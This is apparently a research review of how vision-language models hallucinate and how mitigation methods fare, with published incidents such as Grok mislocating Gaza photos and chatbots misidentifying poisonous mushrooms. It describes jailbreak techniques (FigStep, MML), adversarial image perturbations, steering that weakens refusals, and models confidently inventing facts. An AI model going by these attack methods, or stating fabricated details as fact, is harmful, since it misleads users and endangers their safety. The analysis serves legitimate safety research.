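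Developers can sometimes reduce a model's harmful outputs without knowing their cause. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse by updating only its safety neurons, and the success rate of attacks in which the danger was in the image fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. When they instead updated an equal number of random neurons with the same training, the rate fell to 7.7%.

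## Trials of methods that reduce hallucination, and their effect on safety

Developers began reducing visual hallucination before anyone had established its cause. Some methods retrain the model, and others change how it chooses words, distributes attention or represents the picture. Most improve scores on the CHAIR or POPE benchmarks, but the improvement often shrinks when researchers compare the method with a simpler one or check what the model has stopped mentioning.

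### Training on pairs of answers

Suppose a model describes the kitchen snapshot twice. Both descriptions mention the cat under the table, but one adds a microwave. An annotator, or another model with a list of the room's contents, marks the description without the microwave as better. Preference tuning trains the model on thousands of such pairs. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training:

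gap = log [p(grounded) / p₀(grounded)] − log [p(false) / p₀(false)]

training minimises: −log σ(β × gap)

p is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole description, and p₀ is the frozen copy's probability. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap counts. The loss falls as the gap grows, so training rewards the model for favouring the grounded description over the false one. Each pair includes an example of what not to write, which ordinary training on captions doesn't provide. If the two descriptions are alike except for the microwave, that difference is the main thing the model can learn from.

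The loss depends only on the gap, so training can reduce the loss while making the grounded description less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Suppose both descriptions start with a probability of 0.10, and after training the grounded one has 0.08 and the false one 0.01. The gap in log probability has grown from 0 to log 8, or about 2.1, which lowers the loss, but the probability that both descriptions lost has gone to outputs that nobody compared.

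*Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) gives examples of mixed results from tuning a model with direct preference optimization (DPO). In one, the tuned model gave a wrong answer, began questioning itself and switched to Japanese. In another, it got a general question wrong that the original LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly. In a third, DPO removed a hallucination from a description of a table. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each result occurs.

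### Subtracting the answer to a distorted picture

Contrastive decoding needs no training. For each token, the model runs once with the real picture and once with a distorted one, and a formula combines the two sets of scores:

score = (1 + a) × score with the real picture − a × score with the distorted picture

A higher score means a higher probability, and *a* sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose a photograph shows a fork beside a plate, and the model is about to name the utensil. With *a* = 1, the scores might be:

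| Word | Real picture | Distorted picture | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| knife | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2 × 2.2 − 2.4 = 2.0 |
| fork | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 |

Without the contrast, the model would write "knife". Heavily distorting the picture raises the score for "knife", which suggests that this score comes from the language prior. The distortion also halves the score for "fork", so that score seems to depend on what the picture shows. The combined scores change the choice from "knife" to "fork".

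Subtraction can also give absurd words high scores. If "giraffe" scored −5 with the real picture and −12 with the distorted one, its combined score would be 2.0, the same as "knife". These methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which excludes any word whose probability with the real picture is below a set fraction, often 10%, of the top word's. The constraint keeps "fork", which is 82% as likely as "knife", and excludes "giraffe", which is less than 0.1% as likely.

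The best-known version, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), distorts the picture with random noise. Other versions add a misleading instruction to the prompt or keep only the picture's least informative tokens.

### Why contrastive decoding seemed to work

Two studies found that visual contrastive decoding (VCD), though a sensible idea, doesn't work for the reason its developers gave. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5 with two sets of POPE questions.

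| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random absent objects (COCO photographs) | Plain | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| Likely absent objects (GQA photographs) | Plain | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% |

VCD made the model answer "yes" more often in both cases. When the picture is noisy, the model mostly answers "no", so subtracting those scores pushes the final answer towards "yes". This helps on questions where the model said "yes" too rarely and hurts where it already said "yes" too often. Yin and colleagues got similar gains by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, which does not cure hallucination. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the added instruction raised accuracy on the random questions from 86.7% to 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for VCD.

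The plausibility constraint accounts for other gains. A model can choose its next token by sampling, which draws at random according to the probabilities, or by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. In one of the study's examples, LLaVA-1.5 was asked about a mobile phone that wasn't there, and gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling would produce the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With a threshold of 10%, the constraint excludes "yes", because 8.8% is just under a tenth of 91.2%, and the model always answers correctly without using the distorted picture.

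Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, repeated the comparison using written descriptions and two newer models. They used a version of CHAIR that measures the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
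| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding, the simplest method, was best on all three and needs only one run of the model. The constraint without contrast came close. VCD, which combines the same constraint with contrast, did worse than the constraint alone, so the contrast seems to have cancelled most of the benefit.

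They also examined LLaVA-1.5's internal activations while it answered POPE questions. From the eighth layer onwards, a probe could detect whether the object was in the picture, but VCD's adjustment was almost unrelated to this information. VCD pushed 96.5% of 257 wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes", on average by nearly as much as it pushed correct "yes" answers. The run on the noisy image still contained much of the information about whether the object was there, so subtracting it removed much of what VCD should have amplified.

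As a final check, Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustment with random numbers of similar size. LLaVA-1.5 then mentioned an absent object in 51.4% of its captions, a lower share than with VCD or with the constraint alone. Random numbers contain no information about the picture, so differences of about two points between methods in this test probably mean little. The analysis of the model's internals covered only one model and one benchmark, but together the studies are strong evidence that VCD's reported gains do not come from better use of the picture.

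### Penalising attention sinks

OPERA, a method from 2024, targets attention sinks, which are often commas. After a sink, the model relies more on its summary of the description so far and less on the picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues later exploited these sinks in their attack.

OPERA keeps several candidate descriptions at once, a procedure called beam search, and lowers the score of any candidate in which a sink is forming:

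strength of token j = product of the scaled attention that each later token pays to j

new score = usual score − α × strength of the strongest recent token

Scaling multiplies the attention weights by a constant so that their products don't all shrink towards zero. Suppose the scaled weights from three later tokens to a comma are 2, 3 and 2, which gives the comma a strength of 12. If their weights to the word "cat" are 3, 0.5 and 0.2, its strength is 0.3. Because the weights are multiplied, one high weight has little effect when the others are low, but consistently high weights produce a large penalty. The candidate containing the comma may then rank below another. If the same token remains the strongest for many steps, OPERA goes back to it and continues with a different word.

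VCD and OPERA slow down generation. In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, LLaVA-1.5 took 3.2 seconds to produce a caption without any mitigation method, 6.4 with VCD and 22.6 with OPERA. At seven times the normal delay, OPERA would be too slow for a car and for many chat products.

### Editing an object out of the picture

A more direct approach is to find the false object inside the model and remove it before the model starts writing. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, did this in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They used the logit lens to read words from the vectors that represent the patches of a picture. The model's internal confidence in an object is the highest probability that the lens gives its name at any patch in any layer:

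confidence(object) = maximum over all layers and patches of p(object's name)

Objects in the picture usually had higher confidence than objects that weren't. To remove a suspect object, the researchers took the vector t that the language model uses for its name and subtracted it from each patch vector k that pointed partly in the same direction:

new k = k − α × (k · t / |t|²) × t

Suppose a patch had the vector (3, 4) and "microwave" had the vector (1, 0). With α = 1, the edited patch would be (0, 4), with nothing left in the microwave's direction. The researchers found that α = 3.5 worked best on LLaVA-1.5. That would give (−7.5, 4), so the edit would go beyond removing the microwave's component and push the patch well in the opposite direction.

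When the researchers specified which objects were hallucinated, editing them out one at a time removed 86% of them from LLaVA-1.5's captions. The same procedure removed only 7% of real objects. Hallucinated objects are evidently encoded more weakly than real ones in the model's representation of the image. This fits Veikherman and colleagues' finding that the right information is often available inside a model that answers wrongly.

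When a model is in use, nobody knows in advance which objects are hallucinated, so the researchers also tried removing every object whose internal confidence fell below a threshold. The table shows the number of hallucinated objects in captions of 500 photographs.

| Method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 564 | 583 |
| Greedy decoding | 512 | 532 |
| OPERA | 472 | 462 |
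| Editing | 419 | 444 |

Jiang and colleagues report that their method reduces hallucination by 25.7% and 23.8% compared with beam search, which the method also uses. Compared with greedy decoding, the reductions are 18% and 17%. The same change of baseline lowers OPERA's reductions from 16% and 21% to 8% and 13%. Unlike VCD, both methods still reduce hallucination, but by less than their headline figures.

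The method also has a narrow range because it looks for objects by name. The researchers expect it to struggle with attributes and interactions, such as whether a cat is on a table or under it. Very strong edits made the captions nonsensical. The threshold also flags some real objects as hallucinations. Most of them remain in the caption after the edit, but a small gas flame in the corner of a kitchen might well have low internal confidence, and losing it could matter more than removing several hallucinated objects.

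### Contrastive Neuron Steering

Contrastive Neuron Steering, from February 2026, changes the picture's representation one step earlier, in the image encoder. It uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the encoder's output as about 65,000 units, called neurons, with at most 20 active at a time. Ten "always-on" neurons were among the most active for every picture. They respond to general textures and areas of colour. The others are "image-specific" and respond to things such as cats, grass or strawberries.

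One case they describe resembles the knife-and-fork example. A photograph showed a table with cake, fruit and crackers, but LLaVA-1.5 included a fork in its description. A fork neuron was active, probably because forks and cakes often appear together. When the researchers suppressed it, the model correctly answered that there was no fork. In another picture, a strawberry neuron overwhelmed the apple neurons, and the model called a black apple red.

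They chose those neurons by hand, already knowing the right answer. The automatic version has no such knowledge, so it compares the picture with a noisy copy:

new activation = activation on the picture + λ × (activation on the picture − activation on the noisy copy)

With λ = 1, which worked best, this is the contrastive formula with *a* = 1, applied to encoder neurons instead of word scores. If a cat neuron has activation 6 on the picture and 2 on the noisy copy, its new activation is 10. The method leaves always-on neurons unchanged, because their activations vary a lot but carry little information about the picture. If a fork neuron is active when the picture has no fork, the method would reduce its activation only if noise increased it, and would strengthen the hallucination if noise reduced it.

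On average it helps a little.

| Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random objects (LLaVA-1.5) | 84.6% | 87.8% |
| POPE accuracy, hardest objects (LLaVA-1.5) | 75.9% | 79.2% |
| Captions with an absent object (LLaVA-1.5) | 55.1% | 51.2% |
| Captions with an absent object (LLaVA-NeXT) | 30.2% | 29.2% |
| Responses with a hallucination, AMBER (LLaVA-1.5) | 36.4% | 34.7% |
| Share of real objects mentioned, AMBER (LLaVA-1.5) | 51.0% | 52.4% |

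The last two rows come from AMBER, a benchmark that also measures how much of the picture a response covers. Coverage rose slightly while hallucination fell, so the model did not improve simply by saying less. Scores on four general tests also rose slightly. The method adds 14% to the time per caption and 2% to memory use, far less than VCD or OPERA, but it first requires training a sparse autoencoder for each image encoder.

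The main weakness of these results is that the researchers used sampling as their baseline. In tests by Bendre and colleagues, switching LLaVA-1.5 from sampling to greedy decoding lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object by 7.4 percentage points, almost twice the 3.9-point reduction from steering. The two teams limited captions to different lengths, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the steering method still needs a comparison with greedy decoding.

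The researchers' evidence that image-specific neurons are the main cause of hallucination is also weaker than it looks. When they switched off each picture's most active image-specific neurons, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 63.1%, whereas switching off always-on or random neurons changed it by less than half a percentage point. But the image-specific neurons hold most of what the encoder has recorded about the picture, and any model would make more mistakes without that information. The fork and strawberry cases are better evidence, because in each the researchers corrected an error by changing a single neuron.

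The same control can also cause hallucinations. Raising the activation of one dog neuron made the model describe dogs in pictures that had none. In a complicated scene, this took a very large change to one neuron or modest changes to three. Anyone able to alter a deployed model's activations could use this to make it describe an object that isn't there.

### Fewer errors or fewer words

A model can lower its CHAIR score by naming fewer things. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested how far this explains the published gains. They ran six methods on three 7-billion-parameter models and recorded both hallucinated objects and the share of real objects that each model mentioned.

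On LLaVA-NeXT, the methods that hallucinated less generally also mentioned fewer real objects, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. If each correlation is based on only seven points (the plain model and the six methods), chance alone would produce one this strong about 6 to 8% of the time. AFTER had the lowest hallucination rate on AMBER but also covered less of the picture. VCD increased mentions of both real and false objects.

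In a comparison by Fazli and colleagues, only CAAC and CEI reduced hallucination on CHAIR without making captions omit more real objects. Fazli's group had developed both methods, so another team should repeat the comparison. It also used each method's default settings, and tuning might have helped some of the others.

They then tested the models on MMStar, whose designers removed questions that a model could answer without the picture. No method raised the average score of more than one of the three models. On questions about fine detail, only two of the 18 combinations of method and model gained more than one point, and most lost accuracy. Some scores changed a lot, but in both directions. One method, AGLA, raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points and lowered its science score by 10.4, which looks more like a general disturbance of the model than an improvement in its vision.

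This matters for safety because a more cautious model might fail to mention real hazards, such as a burning gas ring, as well as objects that aren't there, such as an imagined microwave. AMBER's coverage score can register the omission of a flame, but it gives that omission the same weight as the omission of a harmless object such as a spoon.

Most models in these trials are old, and there are some signs that gains shrink on better ones. Contrastive Neuron Steering lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object by 3.9 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 but by only 1.0 on the newer LLaVA-NeXT. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports some of the better results on more recent models. It used greedy decoding throughout, so a switch from sampling can't explain those results.

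| Model | Captions with an absent object, before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 44.6% | 34.8% | 22% |
| Idefics3 | 49.9% | 45.2% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.4% | 43.2% | 9% |
| InternVL3 | 28.4% | 26.4% | 7% |

InternVL3 hallucinated least to begin with and improved least. The comparison does not include the share of real objects mentioned, so some of the improvement could come from listing fewer objects. Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Qwen2.5-VL scored 47.4% here with greedy decoding and 22.8% in the tests by Bendre and colleagues, perhaps because the prompt, caption length or model size differed.

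The methods also help less in conversation. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compared four methods with their base models on 200 pictures and found that most of the improvement on single questions did not carry over to longer exchanges. Zhong and colleagues had shown that one false description can mislead a model for the rest of a conversation, so the methods seem to help least where one error can lead to more.

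Most of these methods also need access to a model's activations or word scores, so only OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could apply them to their own closed models. These trials therefore can't show whether the methods would help in those models.

### The theory that hallucinations and jailbreaks share a structure

Even a method that reliably reduced false statements might do nothing about dangerous requests. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, argue that it would help, because both failures have the same mathematical structure. They describe each as an optimisation problem, in which someone adjusts the input to make a loss as small as possible:

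jailbreak loss = −log p(harmful answer)

hallucination loss = −log(attention to a chosen position) + λ × Σ log(attention to each other position)

To lower the jailbreak loss, an attacker makes the harmful answer more likely. Lowering the hallucination loss concentrates the model's attention on one position in the input. According to the theory, the gradients of the two losses, which give the direction in which to change the input, are closely aligned. The theory also predicts that the losses approach the same value as the model becomes very confident, with nearly all its attention on one position and nearly all its probability on one word.

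The proof of the first claim is circular. It sets the difference between the two losses to zero and works out how attention would have to behave for that to be true. This gives a condition under which the losses would be equal, but no reason to think that real models meet it. The two claims also rely on opposite assumptions, since the proof about the losses assumes that λ approaches zero and the argument about gradients assumes that λ is much larger than 1.

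The definition of hallucination is an even bigger problem, because concentrated attention does not necessarily produce a false statement. In the kitchen snapshot, a model that attends only to the patches showing the cat would have a very low hallucination loss if those patches were the chosen position, but it would probably describe the cat correctly. Veikherman and colleagues also found that models often answer wrongly even when they attend more to the right part of the picture.

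To test the theory, Jin and colleagues optimised both losses for 80 steps on 50 common-sense questions, using LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Both losses fell, but almost any loss falls when optimised. The gradients had a similarity of at least 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. This would be stronger evidence with a baseline, such as the similarity between the jailbreak gradient and the gradient for a harmless target sentence. The researchers also switched off the picture input, so the results provide little evidence about visual hallucination.

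### Whether a defence against one helps with the other

The same study also tested two methods for reducing hallucination, OPERA and VCD, and two jailbreak defences, which are written instructions added to the prompt. It tested all four against both hallucination and jailbreaks. The jailbreak tests used two attacks. FigStep puts the harmful request into the picture as writing, while MML hides a scrambled request in the picture and explains in the text how to decode it. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5.

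| | Correct answers, HallusionBench | FigStep success | MML success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.6% | 82.2% | 86.4% |
| OPERA | 42.8% | 34.8% | 40.4% |
| VCD | 35.6% | 30.6% | 37.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | 32.4% | 36.4% | 43.0% |
| AdaShield-Static | 30.2% | 27.8% | 37.2% |

Every method helped with both problems, and the results for MiniGPT-4 were similar. Although VCD was not designed to stop jailbreaks, it reduced the success of both attacks more than Goal Prioritization did. If these results hold up, a company could use one change to reduce both harmful errors and compliance with harmful requests.

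The jailbreak defences, whose prompts the study prints in full, may reduce hallucinations for simpler reasons than a common cause behind hallucinations and jailbreaks. AdaShield-Static tells the model to "examine the image carefully" for dangerous content, and looking carefully could also reduce false descriptions. Goal Prioritization asks the model to write down its thoughts before it answers, which often improves accuracy on any task.

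VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's score on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading images, by 16 points in this study. The study that introduced Contrastive Neuron Steering tried VCD with the same model and test, but three of the four scores fell by 1 to 3 points and the other rose by only 0.3. The two studies scored the answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

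Jin and colleagues also did not report how often the defended models refused harmless requests. A model that refuses everything, or writes nonsense, would have an attack success rate of zero. They also did not test a control that changes the decoding without targeting hallucination, such as switching from sampling to greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues found that this switch was the real source of VCD's benefits. With such a control, Jin and colleagues could tell whether reducing hallucination stops jailbreaks or whether many kinds of interference with decoding do.

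### A truthfulness fix that weakened refusals

An experiment on a text-only model had the opposite result. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tested two existing methods that change a language model's activations to make its answers more truthful. Both improved the truthfulness of Llama 3 8B but also made it answer harmful requests more often.

They then looked for a single direction in the model's activations that corresponds to hallucination. To find it, they trained a very small addition to the model on wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They steered the model along the resulting direction, where negative strengths steer it away from false answers.

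| Steering strength | Truthful answers | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At the strongest setting, the model gave almost twice as many truthful answers, but it also complied with most of the harmful requests. Changing the setting from 0 to −2 raised truthfulness by 1.2 points and attack success by only 1 to 3 points, but at the next step the model complied with many harmful requests it had previously refused.

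Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to shared attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine which earlier tokens to use. They found considerable overlap between the heads that promote false answers and those that promote refusals. When they altered 20 of the shared heads, the model became much easier to attack. They propose separating the two functions with a sparse autoencoder and protecting the refusal part during later training, and report that this preserved refusals.

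The overlap is a plausible explanation, but the steering table doesn't include a random direction of the same strength for comparison. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that removing random directions from a VLM's activations could make it refuse noticeably less often, so some of the damage here may come from strong steering in any direction.

One of the study's examples also raises doubts about what the steering improved. The original model refused to answer a question about crime and ethnicity, while the "truthful" version gave figures that included 3,444.6, 2,444.9 and 1,344.9 crimes per 100,000 people. Real statistics are very unlikely to have digits that similar, so the steered model probably hallucinated the figures.

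### Why the trials point in opposite directions

Jin et al. and Mahmoud et al. both conclude that hallucination and refusal are linked inside the model, but they disagree about the direction of the link. Less hallucination came with fewer successful attacks in one study and more successful attacks in the other.

The models' starting points may explain part of this. Before any defence, attacks succeeded 75 to 86% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which refused so rarely that nearly any change could only make them safer. Llama 3 complied with less than 1% of the harmful requests, so it had almost no room to improve and nearly any effect would be harmful. A method that merely disturbed a model's usual output might therefore make the first two models safer and Llama 3 less safe, even without any special link between hallucination and safety.

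The methods also differ. OPERA penalises certain patterns of attention as the model writes, whereas steering changes the model's activations directly and can disable refusals along with false answers. Gao and colleagues' findings on H-Neurons imply that suppressing these neurons should instead reduce both false answers and harmful compliance. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by separately applying OPERA, steering and a random change of equal size to one VLM that reliably refuses harmful requests, then measuring false descriptions, harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests after each.

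There is less evidence on whether safety fixes increase errors. In the steering table, the setting with the fewest successful attacks also had the fewest truthful answers, but attacks were already rare without steering, so the safety gain was tiny. The jailbreak defences that Jin and colleagues tested improved accuracy. Neither study measured whether training a model to refuse dangerous pictures more often makes it describe ordinary ones less accurately.

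### Performance under attack

OPERA has had the most adversarial testing. It reduced the success of two jailbreaks, FigStep and MML, but images altered by Wang, Zhang and colleagues eliminated its benefit on MiniGPT-4. Jin and colleagues tested VCD against the same two jailbreaks, and Mahmoud and colleagues tested truthfulness steering on harmful text requests. FigStep and MML already existed and nobody adapted them to the defences, so an attacker who knew that a model used OPERA or VCD might succeed more often.

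Jiang and colleagues tested their editing method on ordinary photographs. The experiments with Contrastive Neuron Steering used random noise to find neurons but did not include adversarial perturbations or harmful requests.

VCD and Contrastive Neuron Steering could make an attack stronger. Both amplify whatever the model detects in the original picture but not in the noisy copy, on the assumption that noise destroys real visual detail. Heavy noise would also destroy an attacker's perturbation of 4/255. If the perturbation raises a "stove off" neuron to 6 and noise lowers it to 1, steering with λ = 1 would raise it to 11. Researchers could check this with little effort by running both methods on pictures altered with VMA, the attack that made LLaVA deny every object it was asked about.

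## Reported failures in systems in use

Experiments can show how a VLM might fail, for example that an altered picture can cause it to output that a plainly visible object is absent. Reports from products in use are less precise, but they are evidence of failures that have already happened. The largest collection, from OWASP, covers many kinds of failure. Most well-documented individual cases with pictures involve news photographs or wild mushrooms.

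### OWASP's incident count

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks for applications built on language models in August. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For this one, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, according to an article by the security company ReversingLabs. Classifiers read the records and found enough detail in 6,639 of them to sort by type of risk. The ranking then combined two sources:

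ranking = 0.75 × practitioners' vote + 0.25 × incident record

The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of incidents couldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

The two sources differed most on misinformation. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), another security company's account of the list. As a result, misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

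OWASP explains that the output of a language model now often triggers a software tool or another program, so "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". In an OWASP press release (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, describes a shift from models that generate content to agents that act autonomously. Invicti gives a hypothetical example in which a coding assistant reports a nonexistent security flaw and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

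This explains why false outputs might do more damage than before, but it may not fully explain the gap. Security practitioners who see hallucination as a reliability issue would probably rank it low among security risks, no matter how often it caused trouble.

The count also covers much more than visual hallucination, so a high position in the record doesn't show how often models misdescribed pictures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives OWASP's definition of misinformation, which is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person, a workflow or an agent. The definition includes output with causes other than hallucination, such as ambiguous prompts. Well-known examples, such as the Air Canada chatbot that gave travellers wrong information, involve only text.

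It also reveals little about attackers. SecureFlag's *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide to the category, notes that attackers can deliberately induce false outputs, but that prompt injection and data poisoning are separate risks on the list. Many attacks on models may therefore count towards those risks instead.

OWASP warns that public incident counts can mislead, and attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents partly to companies' efforts to prevent them. Misinformation may instead be overrepresented, since anyone can post a screenshot of a chatbot's false answer, while a company that discovers an intrusion may keep quiet. The counts are reasonable evidence that false outputs cause real trouble, but determining what part images play requires looking at individual cases.

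### News photographs from Gaza

In August 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, about a photograph of an emaciated girl. Grok answered that it showed a child in Yemen in 2018. The Sun Malaysia's *AI chatbot Grok misidentifies Gaza famine photo as Yemen*, which draws on reporting by the news agency AFP, identifies her as nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, photographed in Gaza City on 2 August 2025. Many people shared Grok's answer. The Bangkok Post's *Grok image checks mislocate photos* (2025) reports that Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, was accused of spreading disinformation.

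Grok made similar errors about other photographs that summer. Al-Monitor (2025) describes one about an earlier AFP picture, and Digital Journal reports that this error led users to accuse the French newspaper Libération. The fact-checks *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) and *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) traced false posts about two more pictures to Grok's answers.

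| Photograph | Grok's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mariam Dawwas, Gaza, August 2025 | Yemen, 2018 | Accusations against Caron |
| Starving child, Gaza, July 2025 (AFP) | Yemen, 2016 | Accusations against Libération |
| Malnourished child, Gaza, July 2025 (AP) | Yemen, 2016 | False posts about the picture's origin |
| Girl pleading for food, Gaza, 2025 (AP) | Iraq, 2014 | False posts about a front-page picture |

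DW quotes an answer from Grok in what appears to be the same case as the last one in the table. The answer included an exact date (10 August 2014), a place near Sinjar mountain, and the claim that the picture was "not from Gaza in 2025".

The Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025) found that Helena Ferro Gouveia, a professional commentator, had attributed another photograph from Gaza to Yemen, apparently because Grok gave a wrong answer. Lusa also points out that a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, easily finds the photograph's real source.

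These answers barely fit the definition of a visual hallucination. Grok seems to have recognised the starving child in the picture, then supplied a place and date that the picture couldn't establish. Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethics researcher whom AFP interviewed, suggested that a typical answer would be that the photograph could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any other country with famine.

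The accusations against Caron and Libération were actual harms. The false answers may also have made people doubt that there was a famine in Gaza, but none of these reports measured that. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the pictures or tricked Grok. Still, someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could keep asking chatbots about it until one gave a wrong answer, then share that answer as proof.

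### Mushrooms and hemlock

The clearest cases of physical injury come from foraging. In November 2025, a man from Wakayama, Japan, picked mushrooms that he thought were edible. SoraNews24 (2025) reports that he tried to show them to staff at a botanical garden, but nobody was available, so he uploaded a photo to an unnamed AI system. It identified the mushrooms as "either shiitake or oyster mushrooms" and edible. He began vomiting about half an hour after eating them, went to hospital and recovered.

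The city's health office investigated the poisoning. Wakayama City's notice, *食中毒事件の発生について*, reports that a museum identified the leftovers as tsukiyotake, a poisonous mushroom, and that a laboratory found its toxin, illudin S, in them. The man's symptoms also matched tsukiyotake poisoning, so there is little doubt about what made him ill.

How much the AI contributed is less certain, because the man already thought the mushrooms were edible. People often make this mistake without using a chatbot. Sakai City's *毒キノコに要注意！*, a leaflet on poisonous mushrooms, lists 105 incidents involving this species in Japan between 2016 and 2025, with 298 patients and no deaths. The best reason to think the AI mattered is that he had wanted an expert's opinion and accepted the AI's answer instead.

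A case in China was more serious. The OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026) reports that a user relied on the chatbot Doubao to identify wild mushrooms, ate a toxic one and suffered acute kidney failure. The evidence is weaker, however, because the entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, and the OECD doesn't present it as its official view. The entry also says that Doubao had given explicit warnings, so the user may have trusted the wrong identification despite them.

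Errors like these occurred before chatbots could accept pictures. Hunter (2024), in the Washington Post, mentions an Oregon family who went to hospital in 2015 and an Ohio man who became seriously ill in 2022, both after identification apps made mistakes. Those apps may have worked quite differently from a VLM, so the cases are better evidence of how people use such tools than of how VLMs fail.

Other reports concern potential harm. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Nearly Kills' Woman After Falsely Claiming Poisonous Plant is Safe* describes how a friend of the YouTuber Kristi sent ChatGPT a picture of poison hemlock, which it identified as carrot tops. Despite the headline, the published exchange documents a dangerous answer but no poisoning. ChatGPT supported its answer by pointing to "finely divided and feathery leaves". That may well have described the photograph accurately, but hemlock has leaves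 like that too, so the explanation sounded careful without helping to tell the two plants apart.

Two South Korean agencies have warned against using generative AI or photo apps to decide whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. The OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification* (2026) summarises their reasons, one of which is that only 17% of the country's native mushrooms are confirmed edible. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't count as another case of harm.

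### Restoring photographs that were never attached

In June 2026, some users found that chatbots would "restore" a photograph that nobody had sent. Gangwar (2026) tested this in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* with a prompt that apologised for the photo's strange content and asked for only the restored image, with "no questions, no explanatory text".

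| What Gangwar supplied | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No attachment | Pointed out that there was no image | Generated invented pictures |
| A blank white image | Generated invented pictures | Returned the blank image |

Other users had reported that ChatGPT also described pictures when none were attached, but Gangwar could not reproduce this. OpenAI might have changed the product in the meantime, or the result might vary between attempts.

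This is image generation rather than description, so it doesn't count as a visual hallucination. The closest parallel is the mirages that Asadi and colleagues studied. The ban on questions may have contributed, since a prompt that allows only a picture as output leaves little room to mention a missing file. Strict output formats seem to have had a similar effect in OpenAI's missing-image tests.

Gangwar found many of the results disturbing and withheld one of Gemini's, but reported no other harm. The harm could be more serious if someone submitted a damaged photograph as evidence without realising that the software had invented the missing parts. This example is hypothetical, and the tests with blank or missing images don't establish how often it would happen.

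### Medicine, vehicles and agents that read screens

There seems to be no well-documented public case in which a VLM's false description of an image led to a patient's injury, a vehicle crash or a damaging action by an agent on a computer. Models missed cancers in Clusmann and colleagues' tests, but this happened in an experiment rather than in clinical use.

The lack of reported cases is only slightly reassuring. A poisonous mushroom can make someone ill within half an hour, while they still remember what the chatbot told them about it. If a model overlooks a tumour, the patient may not learn of it until a year later, after several doctors have been involved, and nobody may think to check what the model wrote. A hospital that discovers the error has reasons to keep it private.

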